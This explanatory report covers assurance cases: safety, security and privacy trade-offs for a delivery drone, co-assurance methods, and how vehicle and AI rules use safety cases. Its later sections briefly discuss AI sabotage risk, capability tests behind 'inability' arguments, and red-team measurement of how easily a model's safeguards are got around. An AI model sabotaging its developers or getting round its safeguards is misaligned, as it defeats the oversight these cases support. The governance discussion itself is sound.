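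The IET wants the organisation responsible for the risk, and its regulator, to be satisfied with any trade-off. It also makes the board accountable. In some companies, safety staff report to the operations director and security staff to the IT director, and neither director can accept a risk on the other's behalf. These companies need an agreed way to pass the decision upwards.

Agreeing on a patching procedure in advance would help. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* requires makers of large aeroplanes to write instructions for maintaining security protection in service, and a drone maker could put its procedure in a similar document. The European Union's Part-IS rules (2026) require aviation organisations to respond to security incidents that could affect safety, so they can't simply wait for the tests to finish once somebody exploits the flaw.

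Safety fixes need security checks too. According to AIA (2022), an American aerospace industry association, anyone who assesses a change to a certified aircraft must now consider cybersecurity. If this work is postponed, it accumulates. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an industry study of driving systems, describes how outdated security requirements leave companies with a backlog of protection and testing work.

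### Recording a crash without keeping everyone's pictures

Recording too little can deprive air accident investigators of evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Congress later required 25-hour recorders on US airliners, although pilots' unions have long worried that the recordings could be misused.

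Keeping the drone's pictures for 30 days would help investigators, but at 1,000 flights a day and 300 pictures per landing, the operator would hold 9 million pictures, many of them of people's gardens. A recorder that overwrites old pictures until there is a crash would keep far fewer. If one flight in 100,000 crashed, the operator would save one set of 300 pictures about every 100 days. The privacy case would include this as its separate rule for crashes.

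This design loses evidence of near misses. If the detector overlooks someone on a lawn and the drone lands a metre away, the drone treats the landing as normal and erases the pictures. The operator could keep pictures for 24 hours so that a complaint could stop them being erased, but it would then hold about 300,000 at any moment. The choice depends on how much the operator would learn from those near misses, so the assurance case should give the reasons for the choice.

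A security requirement can hinder a safety investigation. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) describes a trial in which a supplier wrote requirements for software that tracks an imaginary military delivery drone. One requirement was to wipe sensitive data automatically after capture or tampering. A crash can look much like tampering, so a similar rule on the civilian drone could destroy the evidence investigators need.

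Encryption can resolve this conflict. The drone can carry a key that encrypts recordings, while only the accident investigator holds the key that decrypts them. A thief can't read the recordings, so the drone doesn't need to wipe them. The operator's staff can't browse them either, but this means they need the investigator's help to use them when looking into a neighbour's complaint.

The EU has chosen a different compromise for cars. New cars must record a few seconds of data around a crash, but the recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner.

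It is harder to say who can accept the privacy risk, because it falls on neighbours who have no part in the decision. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use the data remains responsible. Its data protection officer can advise but shouldn't make the decision. If the impact assessment still shows a high risk after all the planned measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The case should therefore include the officer's advice, management's decision and any reply from the authority.

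### An override that an intruder could use

After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep out attackers in the cabin. Someone inside the cockpit can keep the door locked even against the emergency code. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out, with the door working as designed, and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

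The delivery drone's supervisors need a way to interrupt a landing, but an override that anyone could send by radio would be easy to abuse. Suppose the operator requires a login, which fails once in 200 attempts, and supervisors need the override on one flight in 10,000. A supervisor who needed the override would then be locked out on about one flight in 2 million. That figure assumes login failures are unrelated to emergencies, which is doubtful if a power cut can cause both.

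Letting anyone stop the drone may be unsafe, even if only supervisors can give other commands. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of driverless cars in situations such as emergency scenes, argues that stopping is not the same as safety and that authority depends on the context. For example, a car that stops in front of a fire engine may block it. IET also warns that attackers can exploit a fail-safe mode to disable a system.

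The operator could instead require stricter authorization for commands that could do more harm. One supervisor with an ordinary login could send the drone to another landing site on its approved list. An intruder who stole that login could delay parcels but not choose a dangerous site. Cutting the motors in the air would require two supervisors, so that one malicious supervisor could not do it alone. This would make an emergency harder to handle. If each supervisor responds within 10 seconds 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will do so only 81% of the time.

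The record should include the assumption that two supervisors won't conspire, since the cockpit door example shows how much can depend on where designers expect an attacker to be. It should also include the fact that firefighters can't command the drone directly and must phone the control room. The fire service should see that risk before the operator and regulator accept it. Drills in which a login fails would provide evidence that the override works when supervisors need it.

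### Three ways to organise the argument

A unified case puts safety, security and privacy claims under one top claim, so a reviewer can see both sides of a conflict together. But its readers can also see the attack paths, and the whole document has to be revisited after every patch. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue that unified methods have failed to gain wide adoption because they ignore how companies work. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers sometimes rely on secrecy. Security teams are also often small, so their members can't attend every safety meeting.

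Johnson and Kelly prefer separate cases with agreed points at which the teams exchange information. Software would link the teams' records and flag any hazards affected by a change to a vulnerability. They also point out that major security patches can arrive faster than engineers can repeat a full joint analysis. Their paper proposes this approach but doesn't report a trial of it.

Security-informed safety analysis starts from the safety case and re-examines each claim to see whether someone could deliberately make it false. *Security Informed Safety*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), distinguishes safety from security by whether the harm is unintentional or deliberate. If the safety case assumes that the drone's obstacle map is complete, an analyst would ask who could alter the map as well as what might have changed since the survey.

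### What TIGARS learned from a golf cart

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of analysis on a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS). The project partners were Adelard, City University in London, two Japanese universities and the Witz Corporation. The cart had a neural network to recognise people and vehicles, and a safety monitor that included lidar.

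The team adapted a hazard and operability study, in which engineers ask, for each flow of data, what happens if it stops or goes wrong. They added malicious causes and assumed an expert attacker, since anyone could buy a production vehicle and practise on it. For a missing camera image, they listed hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Either could make the cart stop unnecessarily, so they recommended automatic checks of the camera feed and image quality. They found that false speed data could make the cart hit obstacles its lidar had already detected, or brake in the middle of a junction.

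Separate laboratory tests revealed a possible conflict. The cart came to a complete stop after a single brake signal, which was sometimes sent when an object was at a safe distance. The team proposed waiting for several signals in a row before stopping. This would filter out random errors, but an attacker who can forge one signal can probably forge several. It would also delay real emergency stops. At 5 m/s and ten signals a second, waiting for the fifth signal instead of the first would add 2 m to the stopping distance.

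TIGARS is better evidence that the analysis finds deliberate causes than that it resolves conflicts. In one of the method's seven steps, analysts resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policies and document their decisions, but the team applied only the preliminary risk analysis to the cart. The team also applied PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects vehicle safety, and found that the cart's developers had addressed security only in a preliminary way. The cart was a research vehicle, so a production car might do better, but Bloomfield and colleagues expect the code to be challenging for industry.

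### Patterns for connected driving

Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, provide GSN templates with a module for each property and "interplay" modules for the connections between them. Their case study is a satellite positioning unit for a highway autopilot, demonstrated on model cars. One safety goal is that the autopilot activates only on certified roads. A forged position could make it activate elsewhere, so Warg and Skoglund add a security goal of protection against forgery and link the two goals with an arrow. They repeat the link in the more detailed design, where an engineer who changes the protection can see which safety goal relies on it.

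The study shows that the templates can represent a dependency, but these two goals support each other. Warg and Skoglund say that their work doesn't cover how to handle trade-offs. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, from four combinations of two or more for safety, security and privacy to 57 for six properties. Anyone writing an assurance case must show that they have considered every relevant combination.

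The patterns don't specify when the teams should meet. In *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues suggest eight points, four during design and four during testing, where engineers compare documents from three road vehicle standards. They consider eight the minimum but haven't tested whether it is enough. They propose comparing the throughput and total effort of this process with those of a looser one and a fully merged one. That would show which process is most efficient, but researchers would also need to count the conflicts each one missed. All eight points come before release, so they wouldn't help with an urgent patch afterwards.

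### What has changed since 2025

SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) turned Johnson and Kelly's framework into guidance on building a joint safety and security argument. Such guidance had been scarce. Advice on weighing safety and security risks against each other is less developed. In mid-2025, SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* web page listed trade-offs among the topics the group was still considering.

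Dstl's 2025 trial tested software that links safety, security and human factors. In about a week, the supplier produced 23 safety and human-factors requirements and 8 security requirements. Depending on the topic, the requirements covered between 0% and 100% of the points Dstl had set in advance. The specialists were sometimes confused about what their colleagues meant by "risk". One engineer couldn't use the software and sent contributions separately, which left errors in the links between requirements.

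The supplier also included some requirements outside the project's scope, which was limited to tracking software. One was for the drone to detect forged GPS signals. Dstl recommends passing such findings to whoever is responsible for the wider system. Dstl measured how well the requirements covered its list but didn't report how many conflicts the tool exposed, so we can't tell from the trial whether the tool is good at finding them.

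### Choosing an approach

None of these studies compares the three approaches on the same system, so the best choice depends mainly on how an organisation works. A drone start-up with ten engineers and one product could manage a unified case, because the same people would write all of it. The start-up could keep the attack details in an annex for the regulator.

A carmaker has good reasons to keep separate cases with stated interfaces. As Mohamad notes, ISO/SAE 21434 already requires a security case, and suppliers often bring their own arguments. Warg and Skoglund's templates include a "contract" module for checking that a supplier's assumptions fit the car. Their positioning unit is a small example of how this could work.

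Security-informed analysis suits an aircraft maker with an established safety process, since EASA's security rule for large aeroplanes covers only breaches that affect safety. The golf cart study suggests that engineers can adapt a hazard analysis they already know, though security specialists need time to take part. Security-informed analysis wouldn't reveal the conflict over the drone's recorder, because the neighbours' privacy isn't a safety claim. An operator using it still needs a privacy case, and should list the recorder in both the safety and privacy cases.

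## How do rules for road vehicles and other AI systems use assurance cases?

Aviation regulators mostly check compliance with lists of objectives. The United Nations has instead chosen the safety case for driverless cars. General AI rules require much of the evidence an assurance case would contain, but seldom the argument. An assurance case can stop a bad product only if the developer must write one and someone with the power to block the product can reject it. The table compares the main rules on these two conditions, as they stood in early December 2026.

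| Rules | Must the developer present an argument? | Who judges it? | What follows if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a voluntary standard | Yes | An independent assessor, who may work for the same company | The company can't claim conformity, but the law may still let it sell the car |
| UN Regulation 185 (due in force in January 2027) | Yes | The approval authority of one participating country | No approval, so no sales where the law requires it |
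| US federal vehicle law | No | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | The regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Not yet settled | The transport secretary | No authorisation as a self-driving vehicle |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but it must produce many documents | Usually the developer itself | Authorities can order a withdrawal and impose fines |
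| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Nearly, if the developer follows the code of practice | The European Commission | The Commission can demand changes, restrict sales and impose fines |

### UL 4600 and the car's safety case

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that neither of two older standards covers everything a car needs to drive itself. ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that fall short even when nothing has broken.

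UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address and leaves the design and the pass criteria to the developer. The topics include risk assessment, people in and around the vehicle, machine learning, software engineering, data and networks, testing, bought-in components, maintenance and metrics. Each topic has prompts, some of which the developer may set aside with a written reason. The prompts are useful because they give the developer defeaters that other people have already thought of. The author of the drone case had to assume that the hazard analysis was complete. A long list of other engineers' concerns makes that assumption easier to defend, though it can't prove it.

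The standard also requires safety performance indicators, each of which ties a claim to a measurement and a threshold. Suppose a developer claims that its car passes a cyclist too closely no more than once in 10,000 overtakes. If the car does so three times in the first 5,000, the developer has reason to doubt the claim, because a car that only just met the limit would do so at least that often about 1.4% of the time. This warning can come before anyone is hurt, but the developer gets it only for claims that have an indicator.

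Under UL 4600, the developer audits its own assurance case, and then an assessor looks for weak arguments and missing evidence. The assessor can work for the same company but must be independent of the people who built the system. In countries where UL 4600 is voluntary, the company's managers decide what effect an unfavorable assessment has.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the steps that a learned component adds: deriving the component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, specifying and checking the data, testing the trained model and monitoring it on the road. It also calls for an assurance argument about the component, so it does for cars much of what AMLAS does for machine learning in general. Yu and colleagues count it, with UL 4600, among the industry standards that promote assurance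 cases. An argument under ISO/PAS 8800 might show how often a pedestrian detector misses somebody. The UL 4600 case would then have to show that the car is acceptably safe despite those misses.

### What outsiders could check at Aurora

Aurora, an American company that makes self-driving trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. Its top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims, each divided into further claims, support it: the trucks are safe in normal driving, they are safe after a fault, the company finds and fixes safety problems, the trucks cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora said it had completed the case before it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025.

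Outsiders could read the published claims, look for gaps, and look up the crashes that Aurora has to report to the US government. They could not see the test results behind the claims, the thresholds Aurora had set, or the doubts it had considered and dismissed. While preparing for launch, Aurora told investors what percentage of the case was complete, but that figure has the same weakness as counting resolved defeaters, because the last 1% could contain the most serious problem.

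Within weeks of the launch, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed but said that safety didn't require it. Readers of the public framework couldn't tell which company was right. Aurora deserves credit for publishing more than most developers do, but it described its argument without giving readers enough information to test it.

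### The UN makes the safety case a legal requirement

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the US, China and Canada, can turn into national law. Both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, even if they sometimes ask a person to take over.

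The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. European Union rules on fully automated vehicles already require something similar of EU manufacturers, who must provide documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The European Commission (2026) amended these rules in March, but approval authorities or the technical services that work for them still assess compliance.

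Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, says the manufacturer must define the roads, weather, light and traffic the system can handle, and support its claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations or further tests. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers need audited safety management systems covering the system's full life cycle.

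According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This is sensible because a manufacturer can tune a car to a fixed set of track tests, and nobody can drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure a fatal accident rate before each release. But without pass marks, much more depends on the wording of the top claim and on whoever reads the case.

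The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers, and Consumer Reports (2026), which represents their customers, disagree about much, but both told the US regulator that the comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" needs objective measures. The average crash rate would be too lenient a benchmark because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. If such drivers covered 10% of the miles and had 40% of the crashes (invented figures), the rate for everyone else would be a third lower than the average. The public may want an even stricter standard. In a 2024 survey that Consumer Reports cites, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars.

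The draft also stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". As a top claim, this would become false the first time the system caused a crash. The Alliance reasonably prefers a claim about unreasonable risk. That phrase sets no numerical limit either, so the author would have to choose one, put it in a context and defend it.

### Who should read the case?

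Under the UN Regulation, the authority that grants the approval judges the safety case. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities in countries that only accept the approval would need the same expertise, and the UK's representative said they would not. A safety case that convinces one authority can therefore allow a manufacturer to sell in many countries. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it gives manufacturers that can choose where to apply a reason to avoid the strictest authority.

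The Alliance says that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. Its members would prefer lighter assessment, which gives it a reason to make this claim, but it also identifies specific gaps in the draft it reviewed. The draft had no deadline for the authority's decision, no process for settling disagreements and no appeal. It required an independent review of the manufacturer's case but didn't specify whether the reviewer could be an employee, what qualifications the reviewer needed or who would be responsible if the reviewer approved an unsafe system. The UN group is writing guidance on interpreting the rules, which could settle some of these questions.

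In the US, the dispute is over whether anyone should review a safety case before launch. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can step in when it finds a defect, as with the recalls of Zoox's and Waymo's software. The Alliance argues that review before launch would amount to an approval system, which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff to run. The Alliance would accept audits of the manufacturer's documents instead. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases would then become "unreviewed self-attestations".

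Independent review isn't always enough. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave's inquiry criticised the company too. Reviewers also need the time, access and authority to find problems.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that each country decides whether to adopt the regulation and can decline by explaining why. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy it into law. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards have to be objective and measurable, and a requirement to write a good argument doesn't meet that test.

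### Great Britain has a test but no procedure

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if one of its features was designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is a consultation, opened in June, on the principles for deciding whether a vehicle passes. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that there are ten draft principles and that the benchmark is careful and competent human drivers, much as in the UN rules.

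The UK government hasn't settled whether a developer must submit a safety case, because it left the authorisation procedure for a later consultation. Its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for secondary legislation. A requirement seems likely, because the government already asks for a safety case in its code of practice for trials, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, reports that observers widely expect the UK to align with the UN approach. Even if it does, a UN approval wouldn't be enough by itself, since the Act adds its own authorisation, operator licences and supervision on the road.

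### Other AI systems: a format and a list of duties

Cars have a regulator that can demand a safety case. Developers of most other AI systems who want to write one can use ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a standard that applies to any kind of system. Its four parts cover vocabulary, the assurance case, integrity levels (graded targets, a little like aviation's DALs) and assurance throughout a system's life.

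The standard defines a claim more strictly than everyday usage does. A claim has to limit the value of a property, limit the uncertainty about that value, and state the conditions and period it covers. "Our recruitment software is fair" does none of this. A better claim would be "Until next December, for warehouse jobs in Germany, the software rejects qualified women at most 2 percentage points more often than qualified men, with 95% confidence." The standard doesn't determine whether 2 points is acceptable, and no authority checks that judgment.

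The EU AI Act has the opposite strengths. It has legal force, and it classes recruitment software as high-risk, but it requires a set of activities and documents and no overall argument. A developer could still build a case from them. The claims and evidence below are invented:

| Duty under the Act | Claim it could become | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer has reduced every foreseeable risk to an acceptable level | The list of risks, with a test of each countermeasure |
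| Data governance | The training data represent the people who apply | An audit of the data by occupation, region and group |
| Record-keeping | An auditor can reconstruct any rejection | A trial in which an auditor traces rejections chosen at random |
| Human oversight | Recruiters notice and overturn bad rejections | Trials with errors that the recruiters don't know about |
| Accuracy and robustness | The claim about qualified women, above | Results for applicants who were not in the training data |
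| Monitoring after sale | The other claims remain true in use | Monthly rejection rates for each group |

A developer can produce everything in the last column and still have a gap. For example, recruiters might overturn bad rejections in the trial, but in normal work their employer might give them only ten seconds for each applicant. Anyone writing an argument would have to state that the trial resembles normal work, and a reviewer could object. Under the Act, most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so there may be no outside reviewer.

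These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Cars, like aircraft under EASA, are subject to the Act's requirements only through the laws for their own sector.

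### Arguing about a model that can do almost anything

A recruitment tool has one job, but a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, may write a poem and then debug a power station's software. An agent built on such a model can also send emails, run programs and spend money. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify several ways in which these systems disrupt the usual argument. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and sometimes after releasing it. There is often no agreed right answer to test it against. The company using the model may not control it, so the supplier can change it after someone has approved the case.

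The case's author can't limit the top claim to daylight and light rain, the way the drone case does. One proposed substitute is a limit on the model's abilities, because if a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, it doesn't matter who is using it or why. Lee and colleagues cite a template for such "inability" arguments by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, in which tests of the model's capabilities are central. The case's author describes how an attack could happen, chooses tasks that stand in for its difficult steps, and shows that the model fails them even with skilled help.

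An inability argument works only if the tests are very good. A model that succeeds at a task 4% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 20 tests, but if a thousand attackers each tried once, about 40 would succeed. The testers may also have missed a better way of prompting the model. Inability arguments also go out of date with each new model, and AISI's tests of OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy network show how suddenly that can happen. For the strongest models, the claim about hacking is now probably false, so the developer needs a different argument.

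An AI developer can argue that its safeguards are good enough. In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example in which a test team measures how much effort it takes to get around a model's safeguards and obtain dangerous help. A separate calculation uses that measurement to estimate how many attackers would give up. The developer repeats the exercise after release, as people find new ways around the safeguards. The estimate is the weak point because there is little data on how easily attackers get discouraged.

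Another option is comparison, which Lee and colleagues call reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that the system adds to what people already face. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody can look up the correct winner of a tender, but a tester could compare the system with human panels. Suppose two panels agree with each other on 80% of tenders, and the system agrees with each panel on 80%. The system then looks no worse than a second panel. However, the panels may share a bias against small firms, and a system that had learned the same bias would do well on this test. The comparison supports the claim that the system is no worse than the present arrangement, but the author has to show separately that the present arrangement is acceptable.

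Lee and colleagues offer patterns for these situations, as well as for responding to model changes and deciding when a risk has crossed a threshold. They also classify claims, arguments and evidence so that a term such as "robustness claim" means the same thing at different companies. This could help reviewers compare cases, but it doesn't make any of the arguments stronger. One case study of a fairly narrow government tool is also limited evidence that the patterns suit a model with millions of users.

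An assurance case for a single application may not need any of this. A company that uses an agent only to rearrange delivery times can give it access to only the delivery calendar, which creates an operating domain. The company can also insist on a fixed version of the model, or rerun its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. The case for that agent would look much like the case for any other software, except for an added claim that nobody can trick the agent into misusing the calendar.

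### What companies and governments have adopted

Lee and colleagues write that safety cases are becoming central to AI governance. Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has called for safety case reviews before the company releases a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels, but the public doesn't see a full case. Anthropic went further that year by arguing in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, though not negligible. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. METR could check more than outsiders could with Aurora's case, because it saw the argument and some material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, but it had no power to stop a release.

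The EU comes closest to legally requiring assurance cases for general-purpose AI models. Its duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and can show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the code, a developer sends the Commission a report that justifies why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describes the conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This report is in effect an assurance case, although the code doesn't require the tree of claims that would let a reviewer see which evidence supports each claim. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta declined in 2025.

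California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, but it doesn't have to convince an official that its safety reasoning is sound before it releases a model.

Lee and colleagues also describe three tools that would support a fuller system: one to help developers write cases, one to help government bodies or accredited reviewers check them, and a register of approved versions. The register would be especially useful because reviewers could learn from earlier cases, which they can't do with aviation's confidential issue papers. It would also need the same protection against leaks as a security case.

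### What carries over from aviation

Aviation's methods work best on bounded tasks. Collins could check its altitude network because the network had one job and could be compared with an older algorithm. A driverless taxi in one city is harder to check, but its developer can at least describe the streets. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against extending the comparison to general-purpose robots. A robot that follows open-ended instructions may handle objects nobody has tested, and one that is balancing or carrying a load can't simply stop when something goes wrong. The survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5, and the same robot might qualify for a high level when stacking shelves but only T0 when lifting hospital patients.

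Known failure rates carry over less well to AI systems. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a pressure sensor fails and use that figure in a calculation. A chatbot's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it. Suppose it gives dangerously wrong answers to 0.1% of ordinary questions and 10% of questions about medicine doses. If dose questions rise from 1% to 5% of the total, the overall rate triples, from about 0.2% to 0.6%, with no change to the model. Anyone writing an assurance case would have to state the mix of questions as an assumption and monitor it.

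Incident reporting is the easiest aviation practice to copy. The UN rules require manufacturers to report serious events, and NHTSA already collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA sought to extend that system with changes that, according to a later NHTSA notice, reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants each report to say whether the vehicle was outside its design domain and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants companies to report the miles driven, because 10 crashes in 10 million miles is a better record than 5 in 1 million.

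The reports also need sensible thresholds. The Alliance complains that the UN draft counted any injury needing "medical attention", which might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. That objection may be fair, but a threshold that excluded every minor event would lose much of the benefit of reporting. In aviation, near misses are useful because they reveal a problem before anyone dies.

Incidents are harder to notice with other AI systems than with cars. A car's owner knows when it has hit something, but when recruitment software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant just gets a rejection email and the employer never learns that it missed a good candidate. The developer could go years without a complaint and take that as evidence that the software works. To find out whether it does, the developer would have to ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of rejected applications,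 without telling them what the software had decided.
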